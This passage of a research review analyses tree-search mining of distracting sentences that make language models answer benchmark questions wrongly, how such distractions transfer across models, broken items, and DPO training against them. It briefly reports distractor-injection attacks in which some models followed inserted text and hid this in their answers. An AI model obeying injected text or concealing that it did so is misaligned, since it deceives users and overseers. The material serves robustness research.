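To find out whether the search was necessary, Huang and colleagues compared it with three simpler ways of altering a question. One lengthens the question with redundant explanations. Another asks a model once for a distracting addition and uses whatever it writes. The third is DyVal2, an earlier system that uses language models to rewrite test questions. The seven models averaged 84.3% on the original questions, 75.7% on the lengthened ones, 77.4% with the single prompt, 69.1% with DyVal2 and 32.3% with the tree search.

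In this comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 49.5%, a drop of 38.4 points. The paper gives the loss as 49.5%, which is actually the remaining accuracy.

Several things contribute to the 45-point gap between the single prompt and the search. The search makes many attempts, can add several sentences, and keeps only the attempts that made a model fail, whereas the single-prompt method keeps everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the single-prompt distractions, while GPT-4o-mini apparently wrote the ones from the search, judging by the scores. Claude is the stronger model, so this difference in generators probably doesn't favor the search.

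In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the value function and measured the share of questions for which the search found a version to which the model gave no correct answers. This gives some idea of how much the ordering matters.

| Value function | Questions with a successful distraction |
|---|---|
| Success rate and depth | 59% |
| Success rate only | 57% |
| Depth only | 53% |

When the queue is ordered by depth alone, the program expands versions with fewer added sentences first, so it searches the tree level by level. This still found a successful distraction for 53% of questions. Ordering the queue by the target's success rate raised that figure by only six percentage points.

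Even these six points are uncertain. The paper doesn't give the number of questions in the ablation. If there were 100, as in a cost experiment with the same 59% baseline, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points, or somewhat less if every variant of the algorithm used the same questions. The printed algorithm also runs until the queue is empty, so it would eventually extend every version that survives pruning, and the order in which it does so should hardly matter. Either the real program stopped earlier, at a budget the paper leaves out, or much of the difference is noise.

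The search used model feedback both to order the queue and to select the results. The ablation removed only the ordering, so the six-point difference doesn't include the effect of selection. All three programs in the ablation still sampled the target's answers and kept only complete failures. The comparison with the single prompt suggests that selection matters much more than ordering.

A useful control would be to write many separate single-sentence distractions for each question, using the same total number of calls as the tree search, and keep those that make the target fail. This would show whether building on earlier attempts helps. I expect repeated sampling to do fairly well on CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, where most successes came early, so MMLU would be the better test of the tree search.

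### Choosing questions before searching

Some questions, such as which mountain is the highest in the world, are so easy that no added sentence is likely to change the model's answer. Huang and colleagues estimate that the search wastes about 37% of its computation on such questions. They therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether a search would succeed. The program skips any question to which the classifier gives less than a 50% chance of success.

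They fine-tuned four small models to predict which questions the search could break, using 1,080 of the 1,200 questions they had already searched for training and the other 120 for testing. The best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was correct for 81% of the questions it selected and found 84% of those that the search could break. GPT-4o, without training, was correct for 68% of the questions it selected, not much better than the 56% from selecting every question.

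They then ran the search on 100 random questions and on 100 that the classifier had chosen:

| | Without classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a successful distraction | 59% | 82% |
| Mined inputs | 175 | 236 |
| Tokens read by the models | 3.69 million | 3.81 million |
| Tokens written by the models | 1.48 million | 1.57 million |
| Cost per mined input | $0.0082 | $0.0064 |

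The whole run cost about $1.44 without the classifier and $1.51 with it, and the run with the classifier produced about a third more mined inputs. These costs exclude the searches that supplied the classifier's training data, although those searches also produced mined inputs.

The classifier learned from GPT-4o-mini's failures but also helped with other target models. It raised the share of questions on which the search succeeded from 53% to 72% for GPT-4o, and by 17 to 20 points for three large open models. This works because the same questions tend to be vulnerable across models. For any two models, about 82% of questions were vulnerable for both or for neither. If 56% of questions were vulnerable for each model, independently of the other, that figure would be about 51%.

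The classifier makes the search more efficient, but it also removes the questions that models answer most reliably, so the resulting training data contains few easy questions with harmless additions.

### Transfer between models

Huang and colleagues also ran the search with five models on 100 questions from each benchmark, using each model as both generator and target for its own set. The distractions transferred well, even from weaker models to stronger ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored below 50% on the set from Gemma-2-27B.

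Because each model served as both generator and target, the experiment can't separate two explanations. The search may have used the target's feedback to find weaknesses that many models share, or the generators may simply write sentences that distract most models. Running every generator with every target would distinguish these explanations, and it would help anyone who wants to substitute a target that takes less compute to run.

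Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) provide a useful comparison in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words in front of benchmark questions. For each question, they collected twenty answers with the text, using ten different texts, and twenty without it. Individual questions became easier or harder, but the changes were uncorrelated across models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average correlation between two models was 0.00.

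Mined distractions transfer strongly, which suggests that the content of the sentences matters, although the choice of questions may contribute too. If the distractions worked only because any added text changes a model's answers to some questions, they should transfer poorly.

Some individual failures look more like random changes. When asked for the most recent US president who was never *Time*'s Person of the Year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered Gerald Ford. The program then added a sentence about leaders with disputed legacies and another about influential figures whom *Time* has recognized. With these additions, Claude listed Ford as selected in 1974 and concluded that every president had received the title, although neither sentence contains that claim about Ford. This failure may have been due to chance, and a different harmless sentence might have had the same effect.

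### Tests on newer models

The seven models in the attack results date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Zhang and colleagues found that average accuracy now barely changes when the added text is meaningless. Across four benchmarks it moved by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. These averages conceal changes in both directions, so they also measured the average size of the change per question, ignoring its direction, and the average drop among the 10% of questions that suffered most. They estimated how large both figures would be from sampling noise alone and subtracted that amount. The results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points, include:

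| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question | Drop in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The models in this table answered without reasoning first. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its drop in the worst 10% shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Even a little reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much more stable. At the highest reasoning setting, its calculation errors had largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

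Distracting text written for a particular question lowers scores more. The question-specific distractions of Lee and colleagues reduced the average score by 34.2% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 30.3% for gpt-oss-120b, both reasoning models from 2025. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. With an ordinary average, the 38.3% drop for Gemini-2.5-Pro would be about 29%. The drop also varies greatly between tasks. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%, while DeepSeek-R1-0528's fell from 76.0% to 41.4%. On questions that require combining several documents, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 84% to 33%.

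*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports losses of up to 60% from simple distractors at the end of a prompt. Some of the models followed the inserted text and hid this in their answers, so these attacks resemble prompt injection more than the tree-search sentences do.

The weakness was still present in November 2026. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test of a new base model, one not yet trained as an assistant. The developers gave it factual questions along with retrieved documents that didn't contain the answers. These documents lowered its scores by 30–40%, but training on similar examples reduced the drop to 10%.

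None of these tests on newer models adapted the distracting text to the tested model's failures. A search would probably find more harmful distractions, but the size of the drop for 2024 models is a poor guide to how much more harmful they would be.

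## Checking that the right answer has not changed

A search that keeps whatever makes a model fail will also collect broken items, in which the added text has changed the right answer or left no single right answer. Even a sensible response to such an item can count as a failure.

### How broken items accumulate

In an invented example, a generator produces 1,000 candidate distractions, and 20 of them (2%) change the right answer. The target model is marked wrong on 80% of those 20, mostly because its answer takes the change into account, and on 10% of the 980 valid ones. The search keeps these failures, which are 16 broken items and 98 valid ones. About 14% of the kept items are broken, seven times the share among the candidates.

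The result depends heavily on how often valid distractions work:

| Target fails on this share of valid candidates | Valid items kept | Broken items kept | Broken share of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 294 | 16 | 5% |
| 10% | 98 | 16 | 14% |
| 3% | 29 | 16 | 35% |
| 1% | 10 | 16 | 62% |

A more robust model thus produces a dirtier list, even if the generator makes no more mistakes than before.

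A strict definition of failure has the same effect. Suppose the target gives the old answer 5% of the time on a broken item and 40% of the time on an item with a valid distraction. If one attempt decided the result, 95% of the broken items and 60% of the valid ones would count as failures. If all five of five attempts must be wrong, 77% of the broken items still count, but only 8% of the valid ones do. Requiring five wrong answers reduces the number of chance failures, but it also raises the proportion of broken items among those kept.

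*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this concentration in image recognition. People have relabeled the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard data set, so the wrong labels are largely known. About 11.1% of the labels are wrong. The figure is 28% among the images that one older network misclassifies, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main test get wrong. This last group contains about one in five of all the wrongly labeled images, compared with one in sixty of the correctly labeled ones. Ranking images by how little confidence the classifiers have in the label, a common way to look for label errors, finds them at about the same rate (58%). A strict search for hard images is therefore also a decent detector of bad labels, but its users keep the images it finds, including the wrongly labeled ones.

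In one of Guo's exceptions, classifiers could choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and 24.1% of the surviving labels were wrong, far below the 60.4% that the general trend predicted. Multiple-choice questions also restrict the answers, but this probably protects less against broken distractions. The tree search aims each sentence at one of the listed options, so if the sentence does change the right answer, the new one is likely to be on the list.

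The problem is at least as bad in text. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o alter math problems until DeepSeek-V3 failed, with an automatic check that each altered problem kept its meaning. They tried the 574 successful alterations on a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which failed on 114. When people checked those 114, only 60% had kept their original meaning. The model's answer was wrong in about 80% of that group, so fewer than half of the 114 apparent failures were genuine.

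Optimizing the generator can also make it write more broken items. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) fine-tunes a paraphrasing model to fool a classifier. In a small human check, the original paraphraser always preserved the right label, although it rarely fooled the classifier. After fine-tuning, it preserved the label in 59% of cases. An attack can appear to succeed just by replacing a word that determines the right label. One attack in *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a negative text, which made the text positive.

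### What a broken item does in training

In another invented example, a question says that a shop opens at nine and closes at five, and asks how many hours it is open. The answer is eight. A generator adds that the shop closes for an hour at lunch, and the target model answers seven. The program still marks seven as wrong and makes a preference pair with eight as the preferred response and seven as the rejected one. Training on this pair makes the model less likely to give the defensible answer and rewards it for disregarding a relevant fact.

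When new text changes the right answer, the errors in the preference pairs nearly all point the same way, because the preferred response sticks to the old answer and the rejected one takes the new text into account. More data of the same kind would not cancel these errors out. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) suggests that items without a stable best answer may still be usable as preference data because noise averages out over many examples, which is reasonable when the errors point in different directions.

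The same audit also finds errors that derived benchmarks inherit from their sources, sometimes across many generated variants. A tree search could repeat an error in the same way, because one question with a wrong answer key can yield several mined items with that key, even if none of the added sentences changes the right answer.

### The semantic check and the human study

Wang and colleagues say the tree search leaves the original question and answer unmodified. The wording and the answer key do stay the same, but changing the text around the question can make the key wrong. The main safeguard is the language model's check of each altered version.

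The prompt for this check calls the added sentences "irrelevant distractions" before asking whether they matter, which suggests to the judge that they don't. It also omits the answer options and the known answer, so the judge has to work out the right answer itself. This is especially a problem for everyday questions, where, for example, the choice between "might win" and "enemies" depends on the other options.

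Huang and colleagues followed this up with a human study. They randomly selected 200 mined questions made with GPT-4o-mini for each of the four benchmarks. Five computer science undergraduates, divided into two groups, judged whether each altered question was semantically equivalent to the original and whether the answer had stayed the same.

| Benchmark | Semantically equivalent | Answer unchanged | Questions with a changed answer |
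|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93.5% | 98.5% | 3 of 200 |
| OpenbookQA | 90.5% | 94.0% | 12 of 200 |
| CommonsenseQA | 87.0% | 91.0% | 18 of 200 |
| TruthfulQA | 94.0% | 99.0% | 2 of 200 |

In total, the answer had changed in 35 of the 800 questions, or 4.4%. This is much lower than the rate for the altered math problems, and too low to explain the fall in accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 53 points on CommonsenseQA, and the 9% of questions there whose answer had changed could account for at most nine of them. The low rate also fits the table above, because GPT-4o-mini is easy to distract and the search can therefore find plenty of valid failures. The same questions are a less reliable guide to a stronger model's weaknesses. If Claude was marked wrong on every CommonsenseQA question whose answer had changed, those questions would make up about 14% of its failures there.

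The study probably misses some broken items. The paper doesn't report how often the students agreed, and MMLU includes specialized questions that they may not have been able to judge. One is about how relations between the president and Congress developed under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, and the official answer is "None of the above". The program added that international relations in this period often led Congress to take "a more active role" in foreign policy decisions. Qwen2.5-72B then chose the option that Congress asserted its primacy in foreign policy. A student would need some knowledge of American politics to decide whether the added claim is true and whether it is enough to justify that option.

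### Whether length causes the failures

The other safeguard limits inputs to ten times their original length, which is generous for short questions. Roughly 70% of mined OpenbookQA questions grew more than fivefold, so the actual question was less than a fifth of their text.

Even so, a ten-word question can grow to at most 100 words, which is far shorter than the long documents on which models are known to lose accuracy. Huang and colleagues' comparison with lengthened questions also suggests that length is not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. They asked for rewrites ten times as long as the originals, and average accuracy on these fell by only 8.6 points, compared with 52.0 points on the mined questions.

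But the extra words in the rewritten questions are about the question itself, unlike those in the mined ones, so the comparison can't measure how much harm the same amount of neutral, irrelevant text would do. Length might also matter indirectly, by making a question look like a reading exercise. One mined item puts "What is the best medicine?" between two sentences about time and patience bringing relief. Without those sentences, GPT-4o had correctly answered that it depends on the condition. With them, it discussed what "the passage" emphasizes and chose "Time is the best medicine."

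A better control would add the same number of on-topic words in the same positions without favoring any option, then select for failures in the same way. If those questions were nearly as hard as the ones with distractions, the content of the distractions would matter less than it seems to.

### Coffee and growth

In the example about coffee and growth, the official answer is that coffee has no effect. The other options are that it will stunt your growth and that it will prevent you from growing taller. The program added the sentence saying that excessive caffeine may interfere with bone density, and another about teenage diet and skeletal development. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, then chose "prevent you from growing taller".

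A reader has good reason to ignore the added text. It is about excessive caffeine, while the question is about drinking coffee, and a model wrote it to make a wrong option look plausible. Someone who knew the subject would probably not change their mind because of a claim that is hedged with "may" and cites no particular study.

However, the target model has no information about where the sentence came from. In ordinary use, people put information before a question because they want the model to take it into account, and a claim about caffeine, bones and growth is clearly relevant to whether coffee affects growth. A model trained to discard such claims might also discard a real finding that should change its answer.

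I think the text is some evidence, but not enough to justify Phi-3.5-mini's choice. A possible effect of excessive caffeine doesn't show that coffee *will* prevent growth. The official answer is also too definite for someone who takes the text seriously, and no option says that large amounts might have an effect. The item is a poor test of distraction because a careful reader has no good option.

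After DPO, Phi-3.5-mini chose the official answer while still taking the text into account. Its response treated moderate consumption as unlikely to matter much and cautioned against excessive intake. This is arguably the best response, but a checker that grades only the final choice would give the same score to a response that dismissed the evidence entirely.

### Stronger checks

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, has a stricter rule for the wrong answer options that a language model writes. The model doesn't verify its own options, and a separate step rejects any option that a reasonable reading of the source paper could support. An equivalent rule for distractions would reject the coffee sentences. It might also reject many of the most effective distractions, because the generator is meant to make a wrong option seem reasonable.

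Using a newer model as the judge does not solve the problem. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested three recent models on pairs of sentences, one of which is supposed to be more grammatical. For 19 of 348 English pairs, at most half of the human raters had chosen the intended sentence. When choosing the better sentence, the models agreed with the human majority on about 94–95% of all pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But individual models caught only 9–20% of the disputed pairs, while a single person caught 47%. The models' overall agreement was high despite these misses because most labels were right. The gap was smaller in Quebec French, where the models caught 38–46% and one person caught 50%.

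In the invented example with 16 broken items and 98 valid ones, a judge that caught 47% of the broken items would reduce their share from 14% to 8%. The judge would have to catch 15 of the 16 to reduce it to about 1%.

When Tang and Qu also showed the models the intended label, the models caught more disputed English pairs (28–40%) but raised more false alarms, and the combined score never beat that of one human judge. Among pairs that people supported, those the main filter wrongly flagged were 18.9 points harder for ten open models than those it accepted. A judge of distractions could have a similar bias. If a valid distraction misleads the judge, it may wrongly mark the right answer as changed and remove the kind of item the search is meant to find.

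Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Tang and Qu's panel of three models caught 11% of the disputed English pairs. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) includes a problem on which 27 of 48 runs, from 16 model configurations, gave the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have confirmed the error. Distractions that mislead one model often mislead others, so a panel of models may well make the same mistake.

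Having people review every candidate takes a lot of work, but the mined list is much shorter and contains most of the trouble. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this approach on samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong, corrected wrong official answers and removed badly written questions. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures were due to label noise. Their method can miss a bad question if every model gives the official answer, but such a question would not enter a mined list anyway. Correcting answers may be useful for distractions too. The shop question with the lunch break becomes a good training example once its answer is changed to seven, because the model learns from it to use added text when it matters.

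For some tasks, a program can guarantee the answer, as in the graph-based arithmetic problems of Yang and colleagues. An irrelevant quantity in these problems may depend on quantities in the solution, but no quantity in the solution can depend on it, so adding it doesn't change the answer. A program can also check each step of the model's solution. Yang and colleagues did not use model feedback to choose among these additions, but a search could do so without producing broken items, as long as the program turns the graph into words correctly. This wouldn't work for the question about coffee, because no program can calculate how much the added evidence should count.

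## Turning failures into preference pairs

A checked list of mined distractions supplies the rejected responses for DPO, but pairing each one with a right answer may not be enough. DPO only compares the two responses, so training can reduce its loss without making the right answer more likely.

### The loss, with numbers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method. For an input $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

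$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question with its distraction. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Both are in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.72.

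The margin is the difference between the two changes, multiplied by the constant $\beta$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm of that number is a penalty that shrinks as the margin grows.

The formula comes from a standard model of preferences, in which each response has a reward and the chance that it wins a comparison is $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards. DPO expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

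$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the input. Both responses in a pair answer the same input, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and DPO needs no separate reward model.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the margin is 0, and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 8. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 + 8) = 1$ and the loss is 0.313. The margin and loss are the same if training instead lowers the preferred response by 2 nats and the rejected one by 12, since $0.1 \times (-2 + 12) = 1$.

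An invented multiple-choice question shows how different these outcomes can be. The model answers with a single letter. The correct answer is A, and the distraction favors B.

| | Probability of A (right) | Probability of B (distraction's answer) | Other options | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.693 |
| A up 2 nats, B down 8 | 74% | 0.02% | 26% | 0.313 |
| A down 2 nats, B down 12 | 1.4% | 0.0004% | 98.6% | 0.313 |

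In the last row, the model no longer gives the distraction's answer and almost always gives a different wrong one. This result satisfies DPO's objective, even though the right answer is less likely than before.

The gradient doesn't correct this. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that each training step pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight is 0.05 at the start and 0.027 at a margin of 1, so the push weakens equally in both outcomes. The two pushes also act on shared parameters, so pushing one response can move the other in the same direction.

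### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training even though the loss is also falling. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse responses.

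They produced both kinds by training models on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was mostly harmless because variants such as "yes" replaced it.

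Their explanation starts from how a model chooses its next word. It computes a vector $h$ for the text so far and scores each possible word $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with that word's own vector, $W_z$. Training on a pair of single words moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes the score of any word $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

Suppose the vectors are $(-3, 0)$ for "No", $(-4, 1)$ for "Never" and $(3, 0)$ for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(1, -1)$. One step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −3, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +3. "No" rises by 2 relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises by 6 relative to "No". "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other leaves a direction that can favor the opposite meaning.

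For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors along the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They sorted two preference data sets by this score and trained models on 512 pairs at a time. On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect. This matters for distractions because a right and a wrong solution to the same question often share much of their wording. Such a pair may be risky, but one has to check the model's internal vectors to find out.

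Displacement can make training backfire. Razin and colleagues used pairs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses to train it to refuse harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so the model was being trained to prefer one refusal over another. Distraction pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so they resemble pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, which tended to have lower similarity scores. They should therefore be less prone to displacement, on average, than pairs that rank two right answers by style.

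Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the probabilities of preferred responses also fall on test data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several findings that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning tasks. These tasks have few correct responses, so probability lost by a correct response can easily shift to an incorrect one.

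Still, the probability of one particular response can fall without the model becoming less accurate. In a worked solution of 200 word pieces, a loss of 2 nats in total log-probability lowers the probability of each piece by only about 1% on average, and the model can reach the same answer through many other solutions. Someone training on distractions should therefore sample new answers as well as track the probability of the preferred ones.

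### Remedies

Filtering removes the pairs that cause the most displacement. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting for length, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. The drawback is that keeping 5% of 1,200 pairs leaves only 60.

Another remedy adds an SFT term, $-w\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which penalizes any drop in the preferred response's probability. In the worked example, a weight of $w = 0.1$ makes the bad outcome's total loss higher by $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$, which is more than the DPO loss of 0.313. In the refusal experiment, this term also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

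Other methods change how the loss treats the two responses. *ACPO* (2026) constrains them asymmetrically in models that read images. Under standard DPO, the reward of the preferred responses rose early in training and then fell back to about +2, while that of the rejected ones fell to −25. The preferred responses' reward was still positive, meaning they were more likely than at the start of training, so this is milder than the displacement Razin and colleagues define. DPO, DPO-Shift and a third method all reached margins of about 27, but DPO-Shift preserved only about half as much of the preferred responses' gain as ACPO did. The margin alone is therefore a poor measure of whether training is going well.

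### Pairs from earlier answers and from a panel

The simplest method reuses existing answers. Huang and colleagues built about 1,200 preference pairs from the responses in their main experiments. Each pair has a question, a correct answer as the preferred response and a wrong answer as the rejected one. They split the pairs into training and test sets and trained three small models with DPO. All three then did better on questions containing distractions.

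These models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) are not among the seven in the paper's main table of results, so many of the rejected answers were probably other models' mistakes. Using other models' answers may also introduce differences between the chosen and rejected answers that have nothing to do with distraction. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the mined questions than GPT-4o-mini. If right and wrong answers were drawn at random from all seven models' responses to the mined MMLU questions, about 22% of the right answers but only 9% of the wrong ones would come from Claude, compared with about 9% and 18% from GPT-4o-mini. Training on such pairs could partly teach a model to write like Claude.

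*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* describes a more elaborate method. The researchers took prompts from a public collection of training data and inserted a distracting task into each, varying its type and position. Three reasoning models answered every prompt. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled responses as preferred if it was confident they were correct and undistracted, and as rejected if they were distracted or incorrect. The researchers kept only the prompts that at least one of the three models failed to handle well.

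Human and model annotators then kept only the pairs in which the preferred response was better in faithfulness, correctness of steps, completeness and conciseness. The 500 highest-scoring pairs for each of three tasks made up the final set of 1,500. These strict criteria probably removed many mislabeled pairs, but they also selected preferred responses that are more concise as well as less distracted, and DPO can learn either difference. GPT-OSS-120B was also on the panel and one of the annotators, so any preference for its own style could have influenced the data at every stage. DPO on these pairs alone barely changed accuracy, unlike SFT on the preferred kind of response.

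### Preferring the model's own undistracted reasoning

A model can also supply both responses itself, by answering once without the distraction and once with it. In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) built such a method, Debiasing-DPO, for rating teachers from lesson transcripts. They took expert-scored transcripts of US mathematics classes and added a sentence about the teacher or the person asking, such as one crediting the teacher with more than ten years of experience or with none. They argue that the rating should stay the same because the transcript has not changed.

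They measured bias as the average rating with the favorable sentence minus the average with the unfavorable one. They tested GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and four small open models on seven kinds of added context. On a seven-point scale for instructional support, sentences about formal education moved Gemini's ratings by 1.48 points. A coach's opinion that the lesson deserved the highest or the lowest score moved GPT-5's ratings by 2.82 points. The coach's opinion is arguably evidence, since a coach might know something about teaching, but a shift this large is hard to defend.

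Telling the models to consider only relevant information did not solve the problem. With this instruction, the teacher's experience changed GPT-5's ratings of classroom management by 0.45 points, compared with 0.37 without it. Asking for reasoning helped more, though inconsistently, because the added sentence could change the reasoning. Given the same transcript, Llama-3.1-8B praised the teacher's behavior management when told the teacher was experienced, but wrote that the class "quickly becomes disorganized" when told the teacher was inexperienced.

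Debiasing-DPO therefore trains on the reasoning as well as the score:

1. The model reads the transcript without the extra sentence and writes its reasoning and a score. This is the preferred response.
2. The model reads the same transcript with the extra sentence and answers again. This is the rejected response.
3. The DPO loss compares the two responses with the extra sentence in the input both times, so the model learns to write what it would have written without that sentence.
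4. An SFT term, with a weight of 0.1 against 1 for DPO, trains the model to give the expert's score when the extra sentence is absent.

The pairs don't require an answer key, but the SFT term does. Nam and Demszky trained four models with $\beta = 0.1$, using only sentences about teaching experience. GPT-4.1 wrote twenty favorable and twenty unfavorable sentences. The paper's appendix prints the same favorable list twice, presumably by mistake. Nam and Demszky compared the method with SFT on expert scores and with two standard forms of DPO. Ground-truth DPO trains the model to favor the expert's score over its own biased output, and counterfactual DPO trains it to favor its unbiased output over its biased one.

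The first number in each cell below is the remaining bias on instructional support. The second is the rank correlation with the experts' scores, where 0 means no relationship and "constant" means the model gave every lesson the same score.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30; 0.19 | 0.47; 0.21 | 0.79; 0.13 | 0.23; 0.08 |
| SFT | 0.32; 0.09 | 0.46; 0.18 | 0.74; 0.11 | 1.20; 0.29 |
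| Ground-truth DPO | 0.00; constant | 0.00; constant | 0.14; 0.08 | 0.00; constant |
| Counterfactual DPO | 0.00; −0.08 | 0.00; constant | 0.07; −0.01 | 0.00; constant |
| Debiasing-DPO | 0.05; 0.22 | 0.04; 0.23 | 0.15; 0.16 | 0.04; 0.21 |

Debiasing-DPO reduced bias by 84% on average, with similar reductions for all four models. Standard DPO removed more bias, but it did so by making the models useless. In five of its eight runs, the model gave every lesson the same score, so distractions couldn't affect it. In the other three, its scores had almost no relationship to the experts' scores.

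Nam and Demszky attribute the collapse to DPO's objective, which doesn't depend on the absolute probability of the preferred response. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because Debiasing-DPO both trains on the reasoning and adds the SFT term, while counterfactual DPO does neither. A run that trains on the reasoning without the SFT term would show which change prevents the collapse.

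The gain in accuracy is also smaller than the 52% average improvement in rank correlation suggests, because most of that average comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.08 to 0.21. The other three models' correlations rose by 0.02 or 0.03, about 16% on average. Qwen2.5-7B's typical error grew from 1.51 to 1.80 points.

Training on the experience context also reduced bias in similar contexts. Bias shrank in 11 of 12 cases across formal education, certification and educational attainment. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of formal education fell from 0.62 to zero. The training did not reliably reduce bias in contexts that encourage the model to agree with the person asking. Bias grew in five of those eight cases, and the effect of the coach's opinion on Qwen2.5-7B's ratings rose from 3.22 to 3.83 points. Bias related to the teacher's race and gender shrank in three of four models, which is somewhat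 better than the paper's summary suggests.

For mined distractions, this recipe is useful because the target model writes both responses in its own style. But it assumes that the undistracted answer is good. In the earlier example of the shop that closes for lunch, the recipe would label "eight hours" as preferred over the correct "seven", because the model wrote "eight" from a prompt that didn't mention the lunch break. Comparing the answers with the answer key would not reveal this error unless someone had corrected the key, so the check for changed answers is still necessary.

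### The same idea with images

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses preference pairs to train models that answer questions about images. The perturbation is a small change to the pixels, so the method can find it with gradients instead of search. Using ten gradient steps, it looks for the change, within a fixed limit per pixel, that moves the image encoder's output furthest from its output for the original image. The model then describes both images, with its description of the original as the preferred response and its description of the altered image as the rejected one.

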